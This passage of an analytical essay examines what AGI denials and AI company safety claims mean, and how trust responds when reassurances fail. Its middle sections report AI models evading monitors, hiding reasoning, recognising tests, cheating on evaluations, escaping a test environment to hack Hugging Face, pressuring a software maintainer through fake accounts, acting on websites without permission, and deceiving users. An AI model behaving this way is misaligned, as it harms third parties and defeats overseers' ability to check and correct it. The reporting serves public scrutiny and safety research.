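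The two DeepMind papers also compare machines with different groups of people. The 2023 paper uses adults who have the skill in question, while the 2026 paper uses a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. This choice can decide whether a program counts as better than the median human, because a program that plays mediocre chess beats most adults but loses to most chess players.

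### Scoring GPT-5

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they used the theory behind most modern intelligence tests, which divides human ability into broad areas. They chose ten, including mathematics, reasoning, working memory and speed, and gave each 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent.

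GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. The total depends heavily on how one treats that zero. Hendrycks and colleagues took an ordinary average:

(90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) / 10 = 57

This lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that a severe gap in one area should count against the whole score. One simple method is to multiply the ten numbers and take the tenth root, so that a zero in any area makes the whole score zero. GPT-5 then scores zero, as would a system with one zero and nine perfect marks. Hendrycks and colleagues recognised the problem, warning that a system with a total of 90 per cent and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommended reporting all ten scores.

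The definition has other weaknesses. People grade the systems by hand and may disagree. A score of 100 per cent requires mastery of everything tested, which many well-educated adults would not achieve. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition does not say whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it. Even so, of the denials of AGI discussed here, this one is the easiest to check, because someone who says that GPT-5 is not AGI can now point to the memory tests it failed, and a critic can rerun them.

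### The announcement in *Nature*

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived. They used a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They said that there was no decisive test and that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", but that people recognize intelligence in each other from conversation and problem-solving, and should judge machines in the same way.

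Chen and his colleagues sorted the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the university. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what Turing asked for. In a 2025 experiment at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. The second tier is expert work, such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any humans achieve. Chen and his colleagues held that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that nobody demands more of a person.

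Philosophers who discussed the article in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the blog Daily Nous, were mostly unconvinced. Tim Maudlin objected that a gigantic table listing a good reply to every possible message would pass any typed test, though nobody would call it intelligent. He thought it reasonable to consider how an answer was produced. Daniel Story noticed that the article first defined general intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics mentioned bodies and movement, it called that requirement a bias in favour of humans. Kenny Easwaran questioned the assumption that humans have general intelligence at all. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has gone further, telling Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural".

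Marcus and his colleagues replied in *Nature* and at greater length online. They said that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in many environments, and that current systems lacked persistent goals and relied on people to set tasks and correct mistakes. Chen and his colleagues agreed that models do not set their own goals, but compared them to the Oracle of Delphi, which only answered when someone asked. The two groups use different criteria for AGI, so no experiment will resolve their disagreement.

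Marcus criticizes others for redefining AGI in economic terms, yet his own evidence includes an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. He could answer that a truly general intelligence would eventually affect productivity statistics. But companies can take years to reorganize around a new technology, so a small effect on productivity is weak evidence of what the technology can do.

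The enthusiasts set a lower standard. On 6 September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" after OpenAI unveiled its model GPT-6 Astra (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* pointed out that this was his second such declaration that year. The first time, he had cited the popularity of AI agents.

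Marcus answered, fairly, that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". But in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester accused Marcus of changing his own standard. He had helped write the Hendrycks definition, yet in this dispute he used ten requirements from a bet, several of which sound more like superintelligence. Ng has at least proposed a practical test. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), he suggests giving a machine a computer with internet access, having a judge train it for a job over several days, and comparing its work with a skilled person's.

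### What 303 researchers said

Højer and colleagues surveyed researchers between November 2024 and January 2025 and received 303 complete responses, mainly from academics in Europe and North America who work on language technology, machine learning or the brain. Another 86 people started the survey but didn't finish it, and many of them stopped when the questions about intelligence began. Højer and colleagues took this as a hint that even interested researchers find "intelligence" hard to define.

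More than 80 per cent of respondents agreed that intelligence involves generalization, adaptability and reasoning. Only 29 per cent thought current language models were intelligent, and about 40 per cent thought future systems based on similar technology would be. When rating various animals and machines, respondents placed language models between ants and amoebas. Among students, 56 per cent called the models intelligent, compared with about 23 per cent of senior researchers. The 16 per cent whose goal was to build intelligent technology were also more likely to say that it already existed.

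About 71 per cent of respondents denied that the models were intelligent, and 62 per cent said that no adequate test of intelligence exists, so at least a third must have said both. The two answers can be consistent, since no one needs a test to know that a brick is not intelligent, but language models are a much harder case. A layperson who hears "most experts say it isn't intelligent" will probably assume that the experts have measured something.

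The survey's respondents chose whether to take part, so the percentages may not represent the field, and the models they judged are now two years old. Some answers are also puzzling. For example, only 53 per cent marked language models as lacking a physical body, although a chatbot obviously has none.

### Which denials have failed?

| Denial | What would refute it | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
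| Predicting text cannot lead to original mathematics | A checked proof of an open problem that uses new ideas | Refuted |
| The Manhattan model has no coherent map | A consistent map drawn from its routes | Stands, for that model |
| AI doesn't understand, because its mechanism explains what it does | Apparently nothing | Never said enough |
| LaMDA was not sentient | Google never said | Probably true, but never said enough |
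| GPT-5 is not AGI | Full marks in all ten areas of the Hendrycks definition | Stands |
| AGI is at least decades away | AI that can do any intellectual task a human can | Refuted if Chen and his colleagues are right about what AGI means, undecided on Ng's own definition |

Somebody tied each of the three denials, the refuted one and the two that stand, to a particular performance. None of them uses "understand" or "conscious", and the one about GPT-5 uses "AGI" only with a scoring sheet.

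A denial can also be true without addressing what people fear. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer and produce a virus capable of causing a pandemic, one that can run a complex cyberattack on a power grid, and one that can keep itself going indefinitely and defend its own existence. Someone who hears that AGI is decades away may stop worrying about all of them, although that forecast doesn't cover when any of them will arrive.

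## What do AI companies mean when they call a model safe or aligned?

AI companies reassure people by saying that a model is safe, that it is well aligned, or that it poses little risk. They can hardly say that it can't do much, because they advertise how capable their models are. With each major model, a company usually issues a system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks and includes some of the tests behind these claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, has more than 300 pages. A reader can trace most of the reassuring phrases in its summary to a measurement or a judgment.

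### The best-aligned model in the world

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it introduced the model on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, as the smartest and best-aligned in the world. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims only that Astra is better aligned than the company's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and does not compare it with other companies' models.

OpenAI gave two main reasons. Astra did better than Sol on new tests of whether a model respects security boundaries and stays within its assigned task. OpenAI also ran a simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

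A flag means that a monitor noticed something wrong, so the count depends on two things:

flags = misdeeds × share of misdeeds that the monitor notices

A monitor will raise half as many flags if the model misbehaves half as often, or if the monitor notices half as much of the misbehaviour. In the same overview, OpenAI reported that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over the reasoning text it writes before it acts, and it is less likely to put anything incriminating there. OpenAI found this largely by telling the model to evade its monitors, so the finding isn't evidence that Astra hid anything during the 54,000 tasks. Still, a drop in flags is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model has also become harder to monitor.

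Some scores also changed after the launch. Fortune (2026) found that the first and final versions of the launch post differed, including in a figure for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. A spokesperson replied that most evaluations have a few percentage points of noise and that the corrections gave OpenAI's best estimate. Later that month, OpenAI (2026) noted in the system card that it had updated some of the alignment tests. Such corrections are normal, and it is good that OpenAI recorded them, but a difference of a few points can decide which model ranks first in the world.

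Anthropic had made a similar claim in June, when it called Mythos 5 "field-leading" compared with other developers' models on Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic developed. If each company uses its own test, more than one can claim to have the best-aligned model.

### "Very low" risk

A model can also be better aligned than its predecessors but less safe. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of an earlier system card, Anthropic said that of all the models it had released, Claude Mythos Preview was the best aligned "by a significant margin" but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A reader who took "best aligned" to mean "least dangerous" would have concluded the opposite of what Anthropic thought. A model can be both best aligned and most dangerous because risk depends on how much damage misbehavior does as well as how often it occurs. If a model misbehaves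 half as often as its predecessor but does ten times as much damage each time, it causes five times as much harm on average.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic rated alignment risk as "very low", though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. The card's summary originally said "low", and the company corrected it to match the body on 25 June, 16 days after publication. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it said it now rated the risk of catastrophic harm "low rather than very low". A difference in wording that the company had overlooked in editing was now its main change of view on the subject. Calman proposed figures for "negligible" and "minimal", but Anthropic gave no probability for either of its phrases, so outsiders can't tell whether it thought the risk had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

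To arrive at its rating, Anthropic ran about 2,900 sessions of its main audit for each model, using about 1,450 scenarios mostly written by hand. In each session, one AI model played an investigator who put the tested model into awkward situations, and an AI model scored the results. Anthropic also reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from training and monitored most of its staff's use of the model.

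The monitoring showed that, in fewer than one in 10,000 responses, Mythos 5 got around a restriction to finish a task. Even at that low rate, a model that gave ten million responses a day could do this up to 1,000 times a day. Rarer behaviour might not appear in the audit at all. If none of 2,900 independent sessions shows a certain kind of misconduct, the auditors can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it occurs in fewer than about one in 1,000 such sessions.

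### A threshold not reached

The companies also have safety frameworks, which are policies that list dangerous abilities and the precautions each one requires. A system card then reports which thresholds the model has reached. In June Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research.

The company used to support this statement with a set of research tasks. If a model failed them, it presumably couldn't do the research either. Mythos 5 beat the top human benchmark on all but one of the tasks. For example, Anthropic estimated that a person would need 40 hours to make one program 300 times faster, and the model made it 431 times faster. Anthropic wrote that the tasks no longer provided evidence that the model fell short of the threshold.

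Anthropic still judged that the model fell short, mainly because its staff had used Mythos 5 extensively and did not find it close to replacing senior researchers. An internal index of model abilities also showed no sustained acceleration. In the summary, Anthropic added that METR's outside testing was consistent with its conclusion. METR gave the model 38 hard software tasks and could not find an upper limit to its abilities. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information from Anthropic. The results were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion, but because the tests found no upper limit, they would also be consistent with a more capable model.

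Sometimes outside testers can hardly measure a model. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured in human working time. Sol cheated so often that discarding those attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks. METR estimated 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, or from under two working days to more than five working years. METR did not consider this a robust measurement, and relied on the general trend and on other scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol had not reached OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement.

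By 2026, AI companies were relying heavily on expert opinion when they said that a model "does not cross the threshold", though readers of that phrase will probably imagine a measurement. The experts may well be right, since people who have worked with a model for weeks know things that a test misses.

### What safety scores measure

Many AI benchmarks have never been checked in the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues, 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models. Around half set out to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without defining it clearly.

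*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. The paper combined each model's scores on ordinary ability tests into one number and compared it with the model's scores on safety tests. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A company could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score, and report progress on safety, just by building a more capable model. Researchers can't tell from the score alone whether a model is more honest or just better informed, though the test still has some value because ability does help a model avoid some errors.

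Even a well-designed test can produce very different numbers for the same model. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, hoping an AI agent will follow them. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, a single attempt against Mythos 5 succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, but the figure was 4.8 per cent when the attacker had 100 attempts. Anthropic published both figures and warned that fixed collections of known attacks can create "a false sense of security".

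In another test, Anthropic measured whether Mythos 5 could complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. The model almost never succeeded while the monitor could read its reasoning. When the researchers searched for a better prompt, the success rate rose to 9.2 per cent. The company acknowledged that the first result had underestimated the model. Tests of dangerous abilities often underestimate models, because a poor score may reflect how little effort the testers made.

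### When a model recognises a test

AI models can behave differently when they notice signs of a test, much as drivers slow down near speed cameras, so test results can be a poor guide to how they usually behave. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the situations it takes to be real, never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and recognises 90 per cent of tests. Its testers will measure a rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the true rate.

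Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was somewhat more likely than many of its recent models to consider that it might be in a test. By examining activity inside the network, researchers found that this did not always appear in the model's reasoning. They then weakened internal signals that seemed to accompany this suspicion and repeated the audit. Weakening one of the three signals they tried clearly increased unprompted deception. The model also more readily accepted claims of authorization that it couldn't verify. Help with weapons and attempts to gain power remained rare.

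The researchers concluded that the model's ability to recognize tests probably hadn't undermined their overall assessment, partly because some tests used the company's real code, which the model seemed to find hard to tell from ordinary work. Monitoring of staff use had also found little new to worry about. The researchers expected test recognition to matter more with future models.

They also reported that their ways of measuring test recognition were "not mutually consistent". They attributed this to noise and biases in the measurements, and to "evaluation awareness" covering several different things. If several measures of anxiety disagree, a psychologist doesn't know how anxious the patient is. Anthropic likewise can't say precisely how much test recognition distorts its results, because it doesn't yet have a validated measure of test recognition.

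### What happened in 2026

In its *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July 2026, OpenAI said its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize the associated risks" of the new models. Within days, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test inside the company left the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

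On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the intrusion under a headline about the two firms partnering "to address security incident during model evaluation", and called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" in the text. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it "a significant security incident". The head of Hugging Face, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By late August OpenAI was blunter. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) called the intrusion a "warning shot", said that it should never have happened, and admitted that an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission as early as May.

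The intrusion does not strictly refute the system card, which covered the models OpenAI was releasing, with their safeguards on. An unreleased research model drove most of the intrusion, and OpenAI had left the usual safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some of Hugging Face's private data to a public page. But OpenAI later found that the setup its customers use can make this kind of behaviour more than 100 times rarer.

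This defence resembles the EPA's explanation of what it had meant by safe air. In both cases, the statement was about one group of people in one setting, and the harm occurred in another. Hugging Face was not a customer using GPT-5.6 with the safeguards on, and a reader of the card had little reason to expect danger from OpenAI's own tests. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that, judging by such incidents, companies' published tests may not represent how they use their models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

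On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. About a week later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies during tests, which again lacked the monitoring that protects the public versions.

That same month the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, that no harm had resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

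When the institute then replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful, so asking a model what it thinks is right is a poor way to predict what it will do. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better only because they recognised the test, or they may have improved.

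On 9 October Anthropic reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction where it should have stopped. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic called the impact of the incidents minimal, apparently referring to the damage they did. The tip probably did little damage, because the police had marked it as spam, but the police also cared about the delay and called the two months Anthropic took to find and report the tip "unacceptable".

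| Claim beforehand | What happened | Description afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July: safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test | "Unprecedented", then a "warning shot" |
| Anthropic, June: alignment risk of Mythos 5 "very low" | Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in a government test | "A severe form of dishonesty" |
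| Anthropic, April to July: alignment risk of several models "very low" | Claude models acted on real websites without permission | "Minimal" impact |

Anthropic's ratings can be defended if read literally, much like OpenAI's card. The company used "alignment risk" to mean the risk of catastrophic harm, and a false tip to the police is not a catastrophe. It had also warned in the June card that Mythos 5 would occasionally take "reckless or destructive actions" to achieve a user's goal. But few people who read "very low alignment risk" would have expected a model to create fake accounts to pressure a stranger.

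Anthropic changed its rating from "very low" to "low" after the incidents, citing its increased uncertainty following the disclosures about cybersecurity tests. British officials, by contrast, repeated the same assurance about beef after learning in 1990 that BSE could infect cats. Anthropic's ratings would be easier to trust if each came with a list of the events that would change it.

### The model OpenAI held back

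OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August the company paused some of its work on the model's predecessor, Astra, because of cyber concerns, perhaps the first time a leading developer had publicly done so. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

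Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back. *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) lists the requirements it failed as scope, authorisation and accurate reporting of its own actions. These are the qualities an agent most needs to work without human help, and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at such work.

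The Science Media Centre, a British press office set up by scientists, asked experts about OpenAI's decision to halt a roll-out. In its *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision. Asked what "scope" and "authorisation" meant, he said that OpenAI had "not publicly stated" this and offered his own reading, that a system should pursue the goals it has been given while respecting the limits on what it may do. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said that staying within scope means doing only what the user has authorised.

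The same action could pass under one of these similar-sounding readings and fail under the other. Suppose someone asks an agent with access to their calendar to book a flight, and the agent also cancels a meeting that clashes with it. The user had not authorised the cancellation, so the agent went out of scope on Baronchelli's reading, but it may have passed on Barez's if no limit forbade changes to the calendar. Since no agent gets this right every time, a standard also needs a maximum breach rate, such as one in 10,000 tasks.

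OpenAI's decision is still better evidence of a real standard than any sentence in a system card. The company gave up a release it had planned for the following month, so its standard evidently ruled something out and, in Popper's terms, had content. Outsiders don't know how much it ruled out. "Didn't quite" suggests that the model narrowly missed the standard, while "high levels of deception" suggests that it missed by a lot. Baronchelli pointed out that the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

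A company that withholds one model also reassures people about its other models, because it implies that they met its standard. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month. Without a published standard, its users can't tell whether it passed easily or barely.

### The companies' case for disclosure

OpenAI and Anthropic can fairly reply that they no longer offer blanket reassurance. A company that only wanted to calm people would not announce that its new model was harder to monitor, or that its tests could no longer rule out a dangerous ability. Anthropic wrote in the June card that it would generally prefer to be as transparent as possible. OpenAI published a detailed account of its worst security failure within seven weeks of the intrusion, while the British agriculture ministry did nothing comparable in 1990.

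Disclosure also gave outsiders with the time and background to interpret it a chance to anticipate trouble. Before OpenAI revealed its role at Hugging Face, thezvi's blog post *GPT-5.6* concluded from the details OpenAI had published about Sol that the model was too willing to override users' restrictions and had "a lying problem".

Most people see only the launch page, or a headline that repeats it, while the caveats are on page 100 of another document. The EPA made the same mistake when it told New Yorkers that the air was safe and put its measurements on a website. OpenAI could have said in one sentence on its launch page that Astra did better than Sol on the company's own tests but was harder to monitor, instead of calling it "best-aligned in the world".

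### Claims that outsiders could check

Some of the companies' commitments already contain numbers. Anthropic has two thresholds for AI that could run a campaign of political manipulation. A model reaches the first if it can automate more than 50 per cent of the technical steps in a campaign that would normally need several skilled groups. It reaches the second if it can run the whole campaign with less than 10 per cent human oversight.

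Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 had reached the second by giving a version with weaker safety training two simulated campaigns, each with 70 criteria for success. That version met 67 per cent of the criteria in one campaign and 47 per cent in the other. The company concluded that the model would still need substantial human direction. That is a reasonable reading, but the scores don't measure how much direction the model would need. Anyone checking the claim would first have to decide whether to count direction in hours, decisions or messages.

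People also learn little from a threshold unless they know what the company will do when a model crosses it. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the top of its scale, and OpenAI released it with stronger protections. Someone who was reassured that earlier models were "below Critical" might have expected OpenAI not to release a Critical model.

One of OpenAI's new rules is more like the bridge owner's promise to close the bridge if a crack grows. When a monitor raises one of the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The rule specifies a trigger, an action and a deadline, but only someone inside the company can see whether staff follow it.

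A safety case ties such pieces together by stating a claim, arguing for it and linking each step of the argument to evidence, much as the software engineers' standard for assurance cases requires. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview has much of this structure, with a threat model, a list of ways the model could cause a catastrophe, and the evidence bearing on each. In the June card, Anthropic added the possibility of the model sabotaging research at another AI developer. It argued that this was unlikely because the model probably had no such inclination, other developers had limited use of it for that work, and they would probably notice. Anthropic rated the first two reasons as moderately strong, but the third as weak because it can't easily monitor what happens at another company.

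Critics can attack each of those reasons separately, which they can't do with the phrase "very low". The main difficulty is that the reasons may fail together. Suppose a case relies on three safeguards and each has a one in ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three will fail one time in 1,000. If two of them always fail together, for example because a model hides its intentions from both testers and monitors, all three will fail one time in 100. The argument itself may also contain a mistake, as Ord and colleagues warned about safety arguments for the Large Hadron Collider.

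The company usually also writes the case that its model is safe or aligned. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, another of its models, to compare a draft of the alignment assessment with the company's internal discussions. The resulting review described the draft as fair, and Anthropic remarked that the review was perhaps more favorable than the evidence merited.

Outside assessors are a better check. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff roughly the access an employee has, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

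Redactions can matter a great deal, as METR found with its October assessment of Anthropic. Assessors also have difficulty measuring models that cheat or recognise tests, and Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the Hugging Face agents' records "super, super unreliable". Both companies let the assessors in voluntarily, whereas Barez wanted independent oversight so that decisions like the one about GPT-6.1 Astra would not depend on a company's voluntary process.

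Even so, an assessor with this access could answer questions the companies have left open. Someone inside OpenAI could report how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions, how often the bar allows it, and how GPT-6 Astra did on the same test. From those three numbers, customers could learn what "didn't quite meet the bar" meant, and competitors would probably learn little they could use.

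## What happens to trust when a reassurance proves wrong?

Survey and experimental evidence is mixed on whether a failed reassurance destroys trust, although the BSE Inquiry's account of the British public's sense of betrayal suggests that it does. People may stop trusting the person who reassured them, start distrusting others in the same field (trust spillover), or change what they do, for example by giving up beef. These effects don't always occur together.

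### The asymmetry principle

In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, and called this the asymmetry principle. He and his colleagues had asked 103 students to imagine living near a nuclear power plant and to read 45 short news items about its management. The students rated how strongly each item would raise or lower their trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

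Bad news affected trust much more than good news did. A year without safety problems barely raised trust in the plant's managers, while covering up a problem lowered it sharply. The only good news that had a large effect was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down.

Slovic thought trust was easier to lose than to gain partly because an accident or a lie is a definite event that newspapers can report, while nobody can say how many good events make up a day of safe operation. He also thought distrust tends to last, because people who distrust a plant's managers avoid the contact that might change their minds.

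The study has two weaknesses. The students were predicting their own reactions, and the good and bad items were not evenly matched, since a cover-up is a bigger event than a quiet year.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, repeated the exercise with 396 people in Britain, using news about genetically modified food. Bad news again affected trust more than good news. Because the British were divided over modified food, they could also compare people who started with different views. People with firm opinions tended to interpret the news to fit what they already thought. The asymmetry was clearest among people in the middle.

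Two surveys about the nuclear industry and the food supply, described in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), also found that both the type of news and people's initial trust mattered. In *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, Conchie and Burns (2008) reported results consistent with the asymmetry principle among 393 student nurses who judged how openly managers spoke about risks at work.

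A failed reassurance probably reduces trust most among people who had no strong view of the speaker, because those who already distrusted the speaker have little trust left to lose, and supporters can find excuses.

In 2005, the psychologists Mathew White and Richard Eiser found that the asymmetry was also weaker when the news was less specific and when people thought the hazard less dangerous. They didn't vary how specific an earlier promise had been, so their result doesn't show that a vague promise is safer to break.

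### When new evidence contradicts a confident claim

In November 2020, before most people had heard how well the COVID-19 vaccines worked, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). Half read that it was 60 per cent effective, would significantly reduce infections and would let the government lift restrictions. The other half read that it was between 50 and 70 per cent effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Everyone then read that the most reliable research put its effectiveness nearer 40 per cent, which contradicted both announcements.

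At first the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to have the vaccine. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among people who had read the confident version (d = 0.34, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56). Here d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. A d of 0.34 means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read the confident version would have about a 60 per cent chance of having lost more trust, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

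Willingness to be vaccinated also fell further in the confident group, again by 0.34. But the two groups' final answers on vaccination differed by only 0.20, which could have been chance.

The two announcements differed in several ways, including the range, the explanation for it and the cautious wording, so Batteux and colleagues could not tell which of these protected trust. Both also contained a number that research could contradict, and the confident one was more precise. The experiment therefore compares confidence with caution, but doesn't show whether vague claims affect trust differently from checkable ones.

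Charlotte Dries of the University of Potsdam and her colleagues tested something closer to an official reassurance. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), an interview with Dries, describes the online experiment. Some 800 people read a statement from an invented health authority that there was no apparent link between a new vaccine, "CraVAX", and inflammation of the heart muscle. There were four versions:

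- The first mentioned no uncertainty.
- The second said the finding was uncertain without explaining why.
- The third blamed the small number of people who had received the vaccine so far.
- The fourth said it was difficult to track what happened to patients.

When participants later learned the statement had been wrong, those who had read about the uncertainty kept more of their trust in the authority. Explaining the uncertainty did not appear to reduce trust. Dries warned that the setup was very artificial and that her participants were mostly young, educated and used to the internet.

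Expressing uncertainty may also limit the loss of trust when a machine that gives advice makes a mistake. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, people worked with an artificial teammate that made a mistake. Before the mistake, they trusted it about equally whether or not its advice included a measure of uncertainty. Afterward, their trust fell less if the advice had included one.

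It can also help to warn people that advice may change. In an online experiment with 1,399 people during the pandemic, drawing attention to changes in official guidance lowered participants' opinion of health authorities and their willingness to protect themselves. A short warning beforehand that the guidance might change removed this effect.

Dries distinguishes trust, which the audience gives, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the speaker. Trusting someone who does not deserve it is harmful, so if trust falls after a false reassurance, the public may just be correcting a mistake.

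### The price of admitting uncertainty

Officials often fear that people will stop believing them if they admit any doubt. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this happens in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, some participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read either a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 or a statement that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

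Across the four experiments, the average effects, measured as d against a statement with no uncertainty, were:

| How the speaker admitted uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A range of numbers | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a range hardly reduced trust in the source, while a vague sentence reduced it a little. It's reasonable for trust in the number itself to fall, since readers have learned that it is less exact than it looked. In one experiment, doubling or halving the width of the range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. They seem to have noticed the range without being able to tell whether it was wide.

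The BBC let the researchers repeat the test on its live news website in October 2019. Each reader saw one of three versions of an article about unemployment, and 1,531 readers answered questions. Those who read that the rate was "between 3.7% and 4.1%" trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as those who read only that it was 3.9%.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* also found that people trusted the information less when it came with a general admission of uncertainty than when it came with a range. The general admission lowered trust in the source in only one of the paper's two studies.

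Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies also found no effect. However, most of them used invented speakers, and none of the participants faced a minister's risk that opponents would quote an admission of doubt in Parliament.

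Some admissions do reduce trust. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, ran three experiments with 6,489 people on the effects of describing the quality of evidence. People who read that the evidence behind a piece of information was weak trusted the information less and were less inclined to use it. Telling them that the evidence was strong made no significant difference, probably because they had already assumed it was. If an official had explained in May 1990 how thin the evidence on BSE was, people would probably have trusted the official's information less and been less inclined to use it.

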